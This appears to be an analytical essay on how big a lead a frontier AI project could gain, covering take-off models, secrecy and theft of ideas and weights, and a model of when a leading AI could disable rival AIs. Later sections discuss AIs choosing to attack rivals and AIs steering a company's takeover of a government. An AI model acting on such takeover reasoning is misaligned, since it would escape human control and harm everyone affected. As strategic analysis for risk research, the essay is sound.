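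Finally, the scores are noisy, and the conversion from points to months is rough. Epoch's 90 percent interval for o1-mini, a model from 2024, runs from about 133 to 138 points, which is over four months of progress at the long-run trend of 14 points a year. Epoch puts the average open-weight gap since January 2026 at both eight points and four months, but at that trend eight points would be nearly seven months. Presumably the frontier has lately been rising faster, at something like 24 points a year, in which case the three-point gap between OpenAI and Google in October amounted to six weeks of progress. A measured lead of a month or two between laboratories could easily be measurement error.

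### Turning a lag into a capability ratio

Let $A(t)$ be the leader's capability at time $t$, and let $L$ stand for the lag again, as it did in the first section. If the follower travels the same path $L$ months later, its capability is $A(t-L)$, and the leader is ahead by the ratio

$$R(t) = \frac{A(t)}{A(t-L)}$$

If capability grows exponentially, by a factor of $G$ each year, the first section's formula gives a ratio of $G^{L/12}$. This ratio stays constant as long as the growth rate does.

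| Lag | Tenfold growth a year | Thousandfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 32 |

One month of thousandfold growth gives the same ratio as three months of tenfold growth per month, because a thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases in a row.

A "tenfold" increase in capability has no obvious meaning. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in rating points, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, and neither description is more correct. CAISI's scale is similar, since every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. This makes percentage gaps between scores close to meaningless. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low gap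 of about 3 percent in performance. On Epoch's index, 166 is about 2 percent below 169, but adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the gap to about 0.3 percent without any change in the models.

A lag in months does not have this problem, because a follower that needs three months to reach the leader's present level needs three months on any scale. The ratio, however, requires a quantity that can sensibly be multiplied. A fair choice is the amount of research or other mental work an AI can do with its computers. A ratio of 5.6 then means the leader can put 5.6 researchers on a problem for every one of the follower's. This ratio misses differences in the quality of thinking, and adding more weaker researchers might never make up for those.

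**Growth that keeps accelerating.** A common model of AI that improves itself is the equation $\dot{A} = kA^r$, where $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which capability rises. With $r = 1$ growth is exponential. If $r$ is greater than 1, capability goes to infinity at a definite date $T$. For $r = 2$ it is proportional to $1/(T-t)$, which makes the ratio

$$R(t) = 1 + \frac{L}{T-t}$$

A leader with a six-month lead is only 1.25 times as capable as the follower two years before $T$. It is twice as capable six months before $T$, seven times as capable one month before, and about 61 times as capable three days before. The ratio grows without limit as $T$ approaches, because the follower's capability is still finite at $T$ and doesn't become infinite until $T + L$. Even a one-month lead reaches a ratio of 11 with three days to go. For other values of $r$, the ratio is the same expression raised to the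 power $1/(r-1)$, so the sevenfold lead one month before $T$ becomes 49-fold if $r$ is 1.5 and 2.6-fold if $r$ is 3.

**Growth that levels off.** If there is a ceiling $K$, an S-shaped curve is a better description. With time in years, growth that starts out tenfold a year and reaches half of the ceiling at date $m$ follows

$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + 10^{-(t-m)}}$$

A six-month lead gives a ratio of 3.2 between leader and follower early on. The ratio falls to 2.1 when the leader is halfway to the ceiling, 1.2 a year after that, and 1.02 after another year. The follower is still six months behind, but the ratio shrinks because the leader has less left to discover in six months. A leader that expects a plateau therefore knows its advantage is temporary, which may affect whether it keeps a promise.

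### Bostrom's six-month lead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a medium-speed take-off in which the leading project is six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to get from a human baseline to what he calls the crossover, the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. It then takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence, a level far beyond the combined intellect of humanity.

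| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human baseline | Six months short of it |
| 6 | On the way to crossover | Human baseline |
| 9 | Crossover | Three months past baseline |
| 12 | Strong superintelligence | Six months past baseline |
| 15 | Three months beyond it | Crossover |

The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to shut down its competitors.

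The nine months make no difference because both projects go through them. The outcome depends on whether the lead is longer than the last stretch, from crossover to superintelligence. In the running example, with a three-month lag, the leader would finish on the day the follower crossed over. With a one-month lag, the follower would already be two months into the last stretch and about a month from finishing. If the last stretch took two years, a six-month lead would leave both projects in it together for 18 months, and neither would be an easy target during that time. Christiano's view that weaker versions come first suggests something like this longer stretch.

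The example also assumes that the follower keeps to its timetable, neither learning from the leader's progress nor losing access to anything. Nearly every point in the later debate about gradual take-off depends on whether this assumption holds.

### Kokotajlo's hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a soft take-off could still give one project a decisive advantage. On several occasions in the last 300 years, Kokotajlo claimed, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years before. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. No state could conquer the world this way, because none ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. If so, Kokotajlo reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage that a 30-year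 lead would have given then, and technology companies sometimes get that far ahead.

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to argue that a project can extend its lead without innovating faster than everyone else put together. In the model, each project produces innovations and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use all the public innovations plus its own private ones, so the project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Having more innovations helps it make more, so its lead over the second project grows.

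This requires secrets to stay secret for a few years. Kokotajlo thought they could, because spying depends on people working their way into organisations, so it wouldn't speed up a hundredfold along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed another four years to build a bomb. England tried to keep its industrial technology at home and failed, but secrets leak more from an entire economy than from one company.

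His estimate of the lead is a little generous. In his scenario, the leading company starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut its lead to six months by the middle of the take-off. He equates that to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. If the take-off were 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, six months would equate to 5 to 50 years, and the lower half of that range is short of the 30 years he needs.

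Christiano, in reply, doubted that a project would gain by keeping its inventions to itself. Companies charge others to use their inventions and spend the money on inventing more. A project that shares nothing earns less than its competitors, buys less computing power and falls behind. And if its private technology did make it far more productive than anyone else, it could take over the world through ordinary trade.

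Kokotajlo pointed out that AI companies already went for years without a profit because investors or a parent company paid their bills. He came to see that this works less well when the economy is growing very fast, because backers who forgo the growth for three years will end up poor compared with those who took part in it. He then suggested that a government could tax the booming economy and put the proceeds into a secret project. Another participant in the discussion had a simpler suggestion, that a company can sell the use of its technology without showing anyone how it works, as Google does with search. Companies sell access to the closed models of 2026 this way. This weakens Christiano's objection considerably, because a leader can collect the revenue and keep most of the secret.

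Christiano also argued that AI progress will come mainly from computing power, energy, data and other software, and much less from a few gifted people talking to one another. A project with more of these inputs than everyone else combined, he reasoned, would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and would in effect be a coalition of states. He readily agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he found it hard to believe that a company could.

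Kokotajlo replied that small groups have often taken control of much larger ones, as Cortés did in Mexico. He was imagining a company, perhaps already under the control of its own AIs, taking over the US government through lobbying and intrigue rather than by fighting it. That seems reasonable, but it means the lead has to be in political skill, and a company could be a year ahead in general capability while being no better than its rivals at politics.

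In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that he withdrew the argument because he had mixed up two ways of measuring a lead, by the number of hoarded ideas and by time. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed the mistake.

In a hypothetical case, every project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 300 that nobody else has, so the follower is three years behind. If progress then speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year for each project, the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a hoard of 3,000.

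The size of the leader's lead depends on where its extra speed comes from. Kokotajlo compares projects that hoard all their ideas to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If the leader instead takes 90 percent of its new ideas from public research and discovers only 10 percent itself, it is as if a strong wind behind both cars supplied most of the acceleration. The gap then grows slightly in distance but shrinks a lot in time.

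By Kokotajlo's historical yardstick, a decisive lead is about 30 years of progress at the old pace, which in the invented figures is 3,000 ideas, however fast they arrive. The leader has 300 and must discover the other 2,700 itself. If it makes 10 percent of all discoveries, the take-off would have to include 270 years' worth of old-pace progress. At 30 percent, 90 years' worth would be enough. The review's guess is that a company responsible for 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. That is consistent with these figures if the take-off produces about a century's worth of old-pace progress and nobody else rediscovers the ideas the leader hoards. Both conditions could be met at Christiano's speeds, but together they are demanding.

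Kokotajlo still believes the other steps. He also still thinks a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely in an AI take-off than it was in the past, because leaks and espionage will not speed up as much as research does. A commenter on the review suggested that the lead in ideas, rather than the lead in time, might determine who wins, and Kokotajlo agreed that a better model might be built that way.

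The same flaw affects the capability ratios above, since they assume that the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay. If the follower instead trails by a fixed number of ideas, going from tenfold to thousandfold growth a year triples the pace and cuts a six-month lag to two months, so the capability ratio stays at 3.2. Faster progress does not widen the lead when nearly all of the progress is shared, but it does when the acceleration comes from the leader's own secret work, as it would if a company's best unreleased AI were doing most of that company's research.

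There is a little evidence of sharing in the current figures. AISI found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap in hacking while the frontier was advancing rapidly, which would be odd if followers had to rediscover everything on their own. However, AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the larger jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Barry's later figure of six to seven months shows no sign of further narrowing, although it comes from different tests.

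### Which growth curve is plausible

The curve that goes to infinity at a date $T$ gives the leader by far the largest advantage of the three. Ord's work is mainly a reason to doubt that curve. Ord calls the length of one round of self-improvement the generation time and proves that capability can go to infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

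An old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff describes the extreme case, in which computers double in speed after two years. AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. In practice, some steps are hard to speed up. Ord estimates that improving the software around a model might take seconds, designing a better training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. The improvements that can be made quickly affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they probably run out early.

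Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to go through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human researchers. It speeds up as AI takes over the work and the generation time falls, settles at a much faster exponential rate once generations can't get any shorter, and finally plateaus. The table above gives illustrative numbers for a leader that stays three months ahead. If growth sped up from tenfold to thousandfold a year, the ratio would rise from 1.8 to 5.6, then eventually return to 1 as growth plateaued. While growth was speeding up, the leader would also briefly be in a faster phase than the follower. A follower three months behind is one generation behind when a generation takes three months, and about 13 generations behind when it takes a week.

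Neither side could tell in advance how far the acceleration would go. Ord shows that no one can tell from growth over a limited period whether a process will become infinite, and near the borderline, small differences can greatly change the outcome. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent looks like a runaway explosion, but if the pattern continued, capability would never become infinite. A leader deciding whether to attack would have to guess its future lead from data that fit several very different futures.

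Forethought, the organisation behind the proposal for risk-averse AIs, has done much of the recent modelling of acceleration driven by software alone. As Ord summarises it, the argument starts from an economic model of research in which ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, every gain in efficiency also adds researchers. The exponent in the growth equation is then

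$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

where $\lambda$ is less than 1 if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and $\beta$ measures how quickly good ideas run out. Growth accelerates when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. With $\lambda = 0.8$ (an illustration), it accelerates if $\beta$ is 0.5 and slows down if $\beta$ is 1. Ord remarks that this is a model of AI becoming cheaper to run, not more intelligent, so it may be a lower bound.

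In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a model of this kind to estimate how large the acceleration would be. They thought it about 60 percent likely that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 percent likely that they would compress more than ten. If normal progress is tenfold a year, three years in one corresponds to the thousandfold column of the table, and a three-month lag gives a ratio of 5.6. With ten years in one, the same lag gives a ratio of about 316. The AI Futures Project's scenario, in which research ends up ten times as fast, is close to this upper case. In the group's AI Futures Model, which Ord cites, the result similarly depends on whether an AI's judgement about which experiments are worth running improves faster than new ideas become hard to find.

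Ratios in the hundreds assume both that research speeds up about tenfold and that the follower gets nothing from the leader's progress. The second assumption looks doubtful for a gradual take-off in which several projects make much the same advances. The first is open to an objection from researchers at Epoch AI, that AI research needs experiments and experiments need chips. A shortage of chips might soon hold up even a million brilliant AI researchers.

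How strict that limit is remains unsettled, since clever researchers can learn more from each experiment. If it were completely strict, progress could go no faster than the supply of computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a three-month lag gives a ratio of only 1.26, and a six-month lag 1.6. But each country's share of computing power would then be a better measure of the lead than the lag. By their count, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. This sevenfold advantage doesn't disappear when someone steals an idea. However, the American chips belong to several competing companies, so no single AI can use all of them.

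In a gradual take-off, a reasonable guess is that the leader would have between about 1.3 and 6 times the research labour of a rival three months behind. The low end assumes that chips limit everything, and the high end assumes that software speeds up progress threefold while the leader keeps its own gains. The leader would clearly be the strongest, but even a sixfold advantage in research labour might not be enough to win a war.

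Even if capability levels off, the leader may keep what RAND calls a decisive economic advantage. For example, if for six months only the leader has an AI good enough to run automated factories, it might double its stock of factories and power stations while the follower's stays the same. When the follower's AI catches up, the capability ratio is 1, but the leader still owns twice as much, and will continue to as long as both economies grow at the same rate.

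## Estimating the lead when one project has a unique insight

A leader can learn little about its future lead from past lags if one project finds an idea that speeds up only its own progress. Hanson doubts that this will happen, but he has given one of the clearest accounts of how it would. In his account, a research team discovers a powerful insight into how to build a thinking machine and makes an AI that uses it. That AI is better at finding further insights than all the other teams combined. It finds another, rebuilds itself to use it, and continues until it can outlearn the rest of the world. It starts out knowing almost nothing and overtakes everyone within weeks, before any rival has found the first insight.

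Hanson was summarising the view of Yudkowsky, his opponent in a debate that began on a blog in 2008 and continued in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both rounds. ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.)

### Yudkowsky's case for a runaway project

Yudkowsky's main argument is that an AI that redesigns itself creates feedback, because it also improves whatever is doing the redesigning. Human technology has grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same, and he thought it would be very odd if a self-improving AI followed the same curve. In his view, either each improvement leads to too few others and the process peters out, or it runs away. A gentle take-off would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. His argument seems too neat, since Ord's phases, described in the last section,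 include long stretches of ordinary exponential growth even when AI does all the research.

Yudkowsky also drew on human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA with humans and have nearly the same brain areas, yet they do no science. A few late changes to a mind's design might therefore produce a huge jump in its abilities. He called this only a light suggestion, because five million years of separate evolution left time for many changes.

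A jump could also come from a sudden gain in resources. Yudkowsky imagined an AI improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents a great many. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, every later improvement would run on the larger pool of computers.

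To explain why a single project would get all the benefit, Yudkowsky relied on a further argument, that AI projects would find it hard to share improvements. The AI programs of 2008 borrowed very little from one another, and AIs with different designs would store what they had learned in forms that the others could not read. Improvements would therefore stay with the project that made them. In 2011 he guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to understand intelligence, and said that "one or two" might be enough for one machine to outcompete the world.

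### Hanson's reply: many small ideas, widely shared

Hanson asked why nobody had already done this with ordinary tools. The best candidate was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 his group had shown the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The group had foreseen much of modern computing, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which come from a large community of builders and users.

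Hanson compared minds to cities. New York is better than most cities because of the many particular things in it, and its people would not leave for an empty desert with a better street plan. He thought an AI's strength likewise comes mostly from what it knows, so a newcomer with a clever design would start far behind. He attributed humans' success over chimpanzees to culture, which helps a species little until it can pass on enough knowledge, and then helps a great deal. He also expected ideas to pass in both directions between projects. Even a team with thirty insights that its rivals lacked would be missing thirty of theirs.

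Hanson conceded in 2011 that if a single idea matters more than everything else, one team is more likely to have it alone for a time. He also conceded that the faster that team can exploit the idea relative to everything else, the more the gains will be concentrated in that team. So the disagreement is largely about how big individual ideas are. Hanson's strongest evidence is that most of the value of past innovation came from many small contributions, which doesn't rule out an exception.

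The AI of 2026 fits neither man's picture very well. Most leading models are variants of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, so the barrier to sharing that Yudkowsky described has mostly gone. Their ability also comes largely from learning from enormous amounts of text, which is close to what Hanson expected. But Yudkowsky was right that an AI able to do one demanding job could learn many others. He has since admitted that deep learning generalised much earlier and faster than he had argued. He now confidently predicts a runaway only for AIs well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and he is less sure the further below that level an AI is.

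### The three quantities to estimate

The lead from a unique insight is easier to estimate if we separate the size of the jump, how long the idea stays unique, and how long the leader needs to use it.

The size of the jump converts into months in the same way as any other capability ratio. If an idea multiplies capability by $J$, and ordinary progress multiplies it by $G$ a year, then

$$\text{months gained} = 12 \times \frac{\log J}{\log G}$$

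With tenfold growth a year, an idea that gives a tenfold gain provides a one-year lead, and one that gives a thousandfold gain provides a three-year lead. A more typical advance provides a much shorter lead. Muon, a training method that came out of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, cut the training time by 21 percent in October 2024, so the same chips could do about 1.26 times as much training.

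| Size of the jump | Months gained at tenfold growth a year | Months gained at thousandfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Tenfold | 12 | 4 |
| Thousandfold | 36 | 12 |

The numbers in the right-hand column are smaller because rivals make the same progress in less time, which is also why Kokotajlo's hoarded ideas give a shorter lead in a faster take-off.

In the running example, the leader is three months ahead of the follower, which at tenfold growth a year makes it 1.8 times as capable. If the leader finds a tenfold idea, its lead grows to 15 months and it becomes 18 times as capable. If the follower finds the idea, it moves from three months behind to nine months ahead. A project can therefore lose first place suddenly in a unique-insight take-off, which is much less likely in a gradual one.

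All of these leads last only until a rival gets the idea. The time an idea stays unique includes the time rivals need to learn that there is something to look for, find or steal it, and build a system that uses it. The leader also needs time to train its system, let it improve itself, and turn the result into something that affects the outside world. If this takes eighteen months and the idea stays unique for six, a rival will have the same idea before the leader has finished.

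The bigger an idea is, the less time it probably stays unique. A project that depends on a single brilliant insight has the most to gain from secrecy, but that insight may be short enough to fit on a page. An audience member pointed out in 2011 that one key idea is easier to leak than a vast database of linked knowledge.

### Wu's case against a decisive breakthrough

Wu argues that a breakthrough would probably not let one AI dominate. While humans are still in charge, Wu expects that either no decisive breakthrough occurs or everybody soon shares it. Research teams work from the same published science, and AI helps all of them process it. People also leak information, and rivals can infer a good deal about a project from small pieces of it. Later, when several AIs already compete, turning a breakthrough into power still takes time. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but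 the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945. Rivals can use such a delay to make a similar discovery or just prepare a defence.

The first half of this leaves out the most important case, in which one project makes a decisive discovery and keeps it to itself for long enough. Wu's reasons for thinking this unlikely don't rule it out. They are also hard to reconcile with Wu's acceptance, elsewhere in the paper, that switching to a leaked approach may be as hard and slow as starting from scratch. If so, a rival could know the idea for a long time before being able to use it.

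Fission is also a weaker example of a unique insight than it first appears, because physicists in several countries knew about it by 1939. The United States was still the only country with atomic bombs for four years, because it had put far more industry behind the idea than anyone else. Similarly, if two AI projects found the same training method, the one with seven times as many chips could still have a lead.

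Wu's claim that the delay between discovery and use protects rivals is more convincing. Whether the delay protects them for long enough depends on how quickly rivals can reproduce a discovery, and there is now some evidence on that.

### How long ideas have stayed unique

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a similar model in November, and in January 2025 it released R1, along with the model's weights and a description of its training. DeepSeek had therefore reproduced a major idea in about four months, even though OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users.

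Four months probably underestimates how long OpenAI had the idea to itself. Press reports of an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* go back to November 2023, which would make it 14 months. OpenAI had also announced a stronger successor, o3, before R1 came out, so DeepSeek had caught up with the idea but was still behind OpenAI. Still, the idea seems to have helped the whole field more than it helped one company. Tillman (2026), writing for Forethought, thinks letting models spend more computing power on each answer, mainly through long chains of reasoning, has probably sped up AI progress in general.

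**The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** Some discoveries are unique to one project only briefly. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time this takes in the worst case grows exponentially, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. The next day Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, which an internal Claude model had discovered. The two models reached the result independently, as Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*.

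Two laboratories with similar models can evidently reach the same deep result at nearly the same time. But both knew the question in advance, because it was famous, and both could check an answer by computer. A project looking for a better way to train AI has neither advantage. The comparison is also between two of the strongest laboratories in the world, so it is weak evidence about a follower seven months behind. Any list of such cases also has a selection effect, because it would omit a company that made a discovery no one else matched and kept it secret.

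The refutation also shows that an idea can be famous without producing a large jump. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every possibility only for inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. For practical purposes $J$ is 1, and a leader that had kept the algorithm secret for a decade would have gained nothing from it in a war.

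Sometimes a rival needs only to hear that something has worked. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. On 1 September they set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. It proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web reports that the effort used about 10,000 agents running for 88 hours and cost millions of dollars.

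According to Scientific American, their model used an existing technique called forcing, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on closely related problems at the time. This is much as Hanson and Wu would expect, since the breakthrough rested on shared work and others were close behind. However, the rumour led OpenAI to work on different problems from the ones supposedly solved, so the episode is evidence that news of success prompts a search, but not that a rival can copy a secret from a rumour.

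**Open-ended research questions.** Ideas about training AI may be harder to rediscover than proofs, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether such an idea is good. In the July 2026 study *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

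If a follower's AI can do no better than this, a good training idea might stay unique until somebody leaks it, which would make Yudkowsky's scenario easier to believe. But these were only two papers, and a few thousand dollars is very little compared with what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. A real follower would also have human researchers, and humans wrote both papers.

The same weakness would slow the leader down. Its AI has to turn the first insight into a second and a third, and agents like those in the study seem unlikely to manage that.

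Engineering is still a large part of the work. Clark (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI already automates a major component of AI research. He cites measurements by METR, an evaluation group, showing that the longest tasks models complete half the time grew from about 30 seconds of a skilled person's work in 2022 to about 12 hours by early 2026. An insight found by humans could therefore spread through the leader's own systems very quickly, even if its AI could not have found it. Results in mathematics also suggest that AI's difficulty is only partly a shortage of ideas. Models find deep ideas when a proof checker can verify their success, and do worse when someone has to judge whether an experiment was worth running.

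### Leaks, theft and copying

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2011 about whether a company could keep a secret. Hanson said that firms in every industry try and fail, so teams rarely get far ahead. Yudkowsky answered that secrecy costs money and that America's National Security Agency manages it. The agency has also had major leaks, including Edward Snowden's in 2013. However, an AI project might need to keep its secret for only a few months.

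A rival that cannot discover the idea could steal the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies cannot currently stop a state from stealing a model. They cite a five-level security scale, where the highest level means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most experts place the companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

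Stolen weights limit the lag to the age of the stolen model plus the time the follower needs to get it running. If the follower steals the leader's newest model every six months, it can never be much more than six months behind, however important the leader's insight was. The follower still needs enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. The weights may not reveal how the leader trained them, in which case the follower has the leader's current AI but cannot build the next one.

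Copying through outputs, or distillation, is easier. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model through its public interface and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer much of what the model does, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give it as one reason that catching up may cost less than pushing the frontier. But it works only if the leader sells access. A project with an idea worth a three-year lead would do better to keep its strongest AI to itself, if it could pay for it some other way.

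Theft and distillation help a follower more in a gradual take-off than in a sudden one. They bring the follower up to a level the leader has already reached, and a leader whose AI improves greatly within weeks might be far beyond that level before the copy is ready.

### How long the leader needs to use the idea

A brilliant AI may still have to wait for experiments, because better reasoning helps it choose what to test but doesn't make cells grow or metals fatigue any faster. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but didn't detect it until 2012. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that the need for experiments rules out a take-off within days or weeks if the take-off depends on inventing new physical technology.

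Luuk's model treats research as a series of choices among untested hypotheses, of which a fraction $r$ are productive. An AI of intelligence $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, picks the best one with probability $\beta$ and otherwise picks at random. Its chance of a productive choice is

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

The smarter AI's speed advantage is the ratio of the two AIs' chances of choosing a productive hypothesis. If half of the hypotheses are productive, a perfect chooser ($\beta = 1$) is 1.8 times as fast as an AI with $\beta = 0.1$. If a tenth are productive, it is 5.3 times as fast. Its advantage can never exceed ten, the ratio of the two values of $\beta$.

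Luuk sees this as a dilemma for anyone who predicts a fast take-off. If good hypotheses are common, a less intelligent rival finds them almost as quickly. If they are rare, intelligence gives a large advantage but doesn't shorten the tests. In simulations where physical tests took 100 times as long as digital ones, even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to make every discovery in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting.

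The limit of ten is less convincing than it looks, because it assumes that intelligence affects only the choice of the next test. A much smarter AI might also design quicker experiments, run many at once, or learn more from each. The limit also depends on how good the weaker AI is, and in Luuk's widest comparison it is a thousand. The minimum time is the stronger part of the argument, since some tests are slow no matter who designs them.

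Luuk's model contains no competing projects. Slow experiments would hold back both a leader and a follower, but they also help the follower by giving it more time to find, steal or copy the idea. If a new weapon needs two years of physical testing and the idea behind it stays unique for 14 months, the follower has ten months to work with the idea before the leader's weapon is ready.

The exception is a purely digital field, where an AI can run tests at the speed of its computers. Luuk accepts that an AI could gain power quickly there, for instance by moving money at machine speed or by using stolen credentials to reconfigure cloud computers. An attack might also need no discoveries if a dangerous system already exists and is protected only by a weak password or a single official. Luuk proposes requiring physical keys or several people's approval for important actions. In the digital simulations,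 adding compulsory approvals cut a highly intelligent AI's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because the smarter AI wasted so little time elsewhere that waiting made up most of its schedule.

AI research falls between the two settings because its experiments are digital but large training runs are slow. Self-improvement within weeks would therefore have to come mostly from changes that do not need a large new training run.

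Suppose the leader in the running example finds a tenfold idea that also raises its growth from tenfold to a hundredfold a year. The follower copies it after four months, about as long as DeepSeek took to follow o1. The leader's advantage jumps from 1.8-fold to 18-fold at once and reaches 38-fold just before the follower copies the idea, then drops to 3.8-fold. At the new pace, that is a lag of three and a half months, slightly more than the original three. To use its 38-fold advantage, the leader would have to act before the four months ran out, so it could use only digital attacks and weapons that had already been built.

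## Converting a lead into a chance of victory

A three-month lead might be enough to win a war if the leader can prepare its attack in a week, but it is useless if preparation takes two years. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein based a model on this comparison between lead and preparation time in a 2023 draft about whether the future will contain one superintelligent AI or several.

### A race between attack and defence

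Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has two AIs that go through the same take-off, one later than the other. In the model, take-off ends when an AI acts on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence, even if it is not yet superintelligent. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence in place and fails against one that has. The leader finishes its take-off first and starts preparing to attack. The follower finishes later, by the length of the lag, and starts preparing to defend. The leader therefore wins if

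$$T_{\text{attack}} < T_{\text{lag}} + T_{\text{defence}}$$

The condition favours the attacker, because the follower has to make up the whole lag by preparing faster than the leader. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even with no lag. If the lag alone is longer than the attack time, the leader wins before the follower can start a defence.

Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as normally distributed. They work out two cases, which are easiest to read in days.

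| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Leader's chance of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (± 3) | 6 (± 1) | 3 (± 1) | Nearly 100 percent |
| 15 (± 3) | 30 (± 3) | 3 (± 1) | About 0.3 percent |

In the first case, the leader attacks on about day 6, long before the follower has finished its take-off. In the second, the follower has a defence ready on about day 18, and the leader attacks 12 days too late. The standard deviation of that 12-day gap is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the leader wins only if the timing is at least 2.75 standard deviations better than average.

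The 0.3 percent figure depends heavily on the small standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the attack time were 15 days instead of 3, and the averages stayed the same, the leader's chance of victory would be about 22 percent. Nobody has measured how long a war between AIs takes, so the larger standard deviation seems easier to defend.

In the running example, the lag is about 90 days. If the leader can prepare a cyberattack in three weeks, it wins no matter how quickly the follower builds defences. If the leader needs a weapon that takes two years to develop, it loses to any follower that can build a defence in less than 21 months.

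An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. In a later version of the model, each AI considers both its chance of victory and what it would gain or lose, much as in the attack threshold. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack almost always, unless failure carries a substantial penalty. But they assume the AIs do not bargain, so the leader never gets an offer that might make peace worth more.

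The follower can attack too, but it wins only if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. In the first case, the lag plus attack time is 66 days and the defence time is 3, so the follower would lose. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead therefore has a much lower chance of victory than one that knows it is. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower, its chance in the first case drops from nearly 100 percent to about 50. It would still attack if its threshold were 30 percent, but not if it were 80 percent.

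### Why the length of take-off drops out

Take-off time does not appear in the condition for victory because both AIs go through it. The full condition is that the leader's take-off time plus its attack time must be less than the lag plus the follower's take-off time plus its defence time, and the two take-off times cancel. If the lag, attack time and defence time stay the same, the result is the same whether take-off lasts one week or ten years, and whatever its shape.

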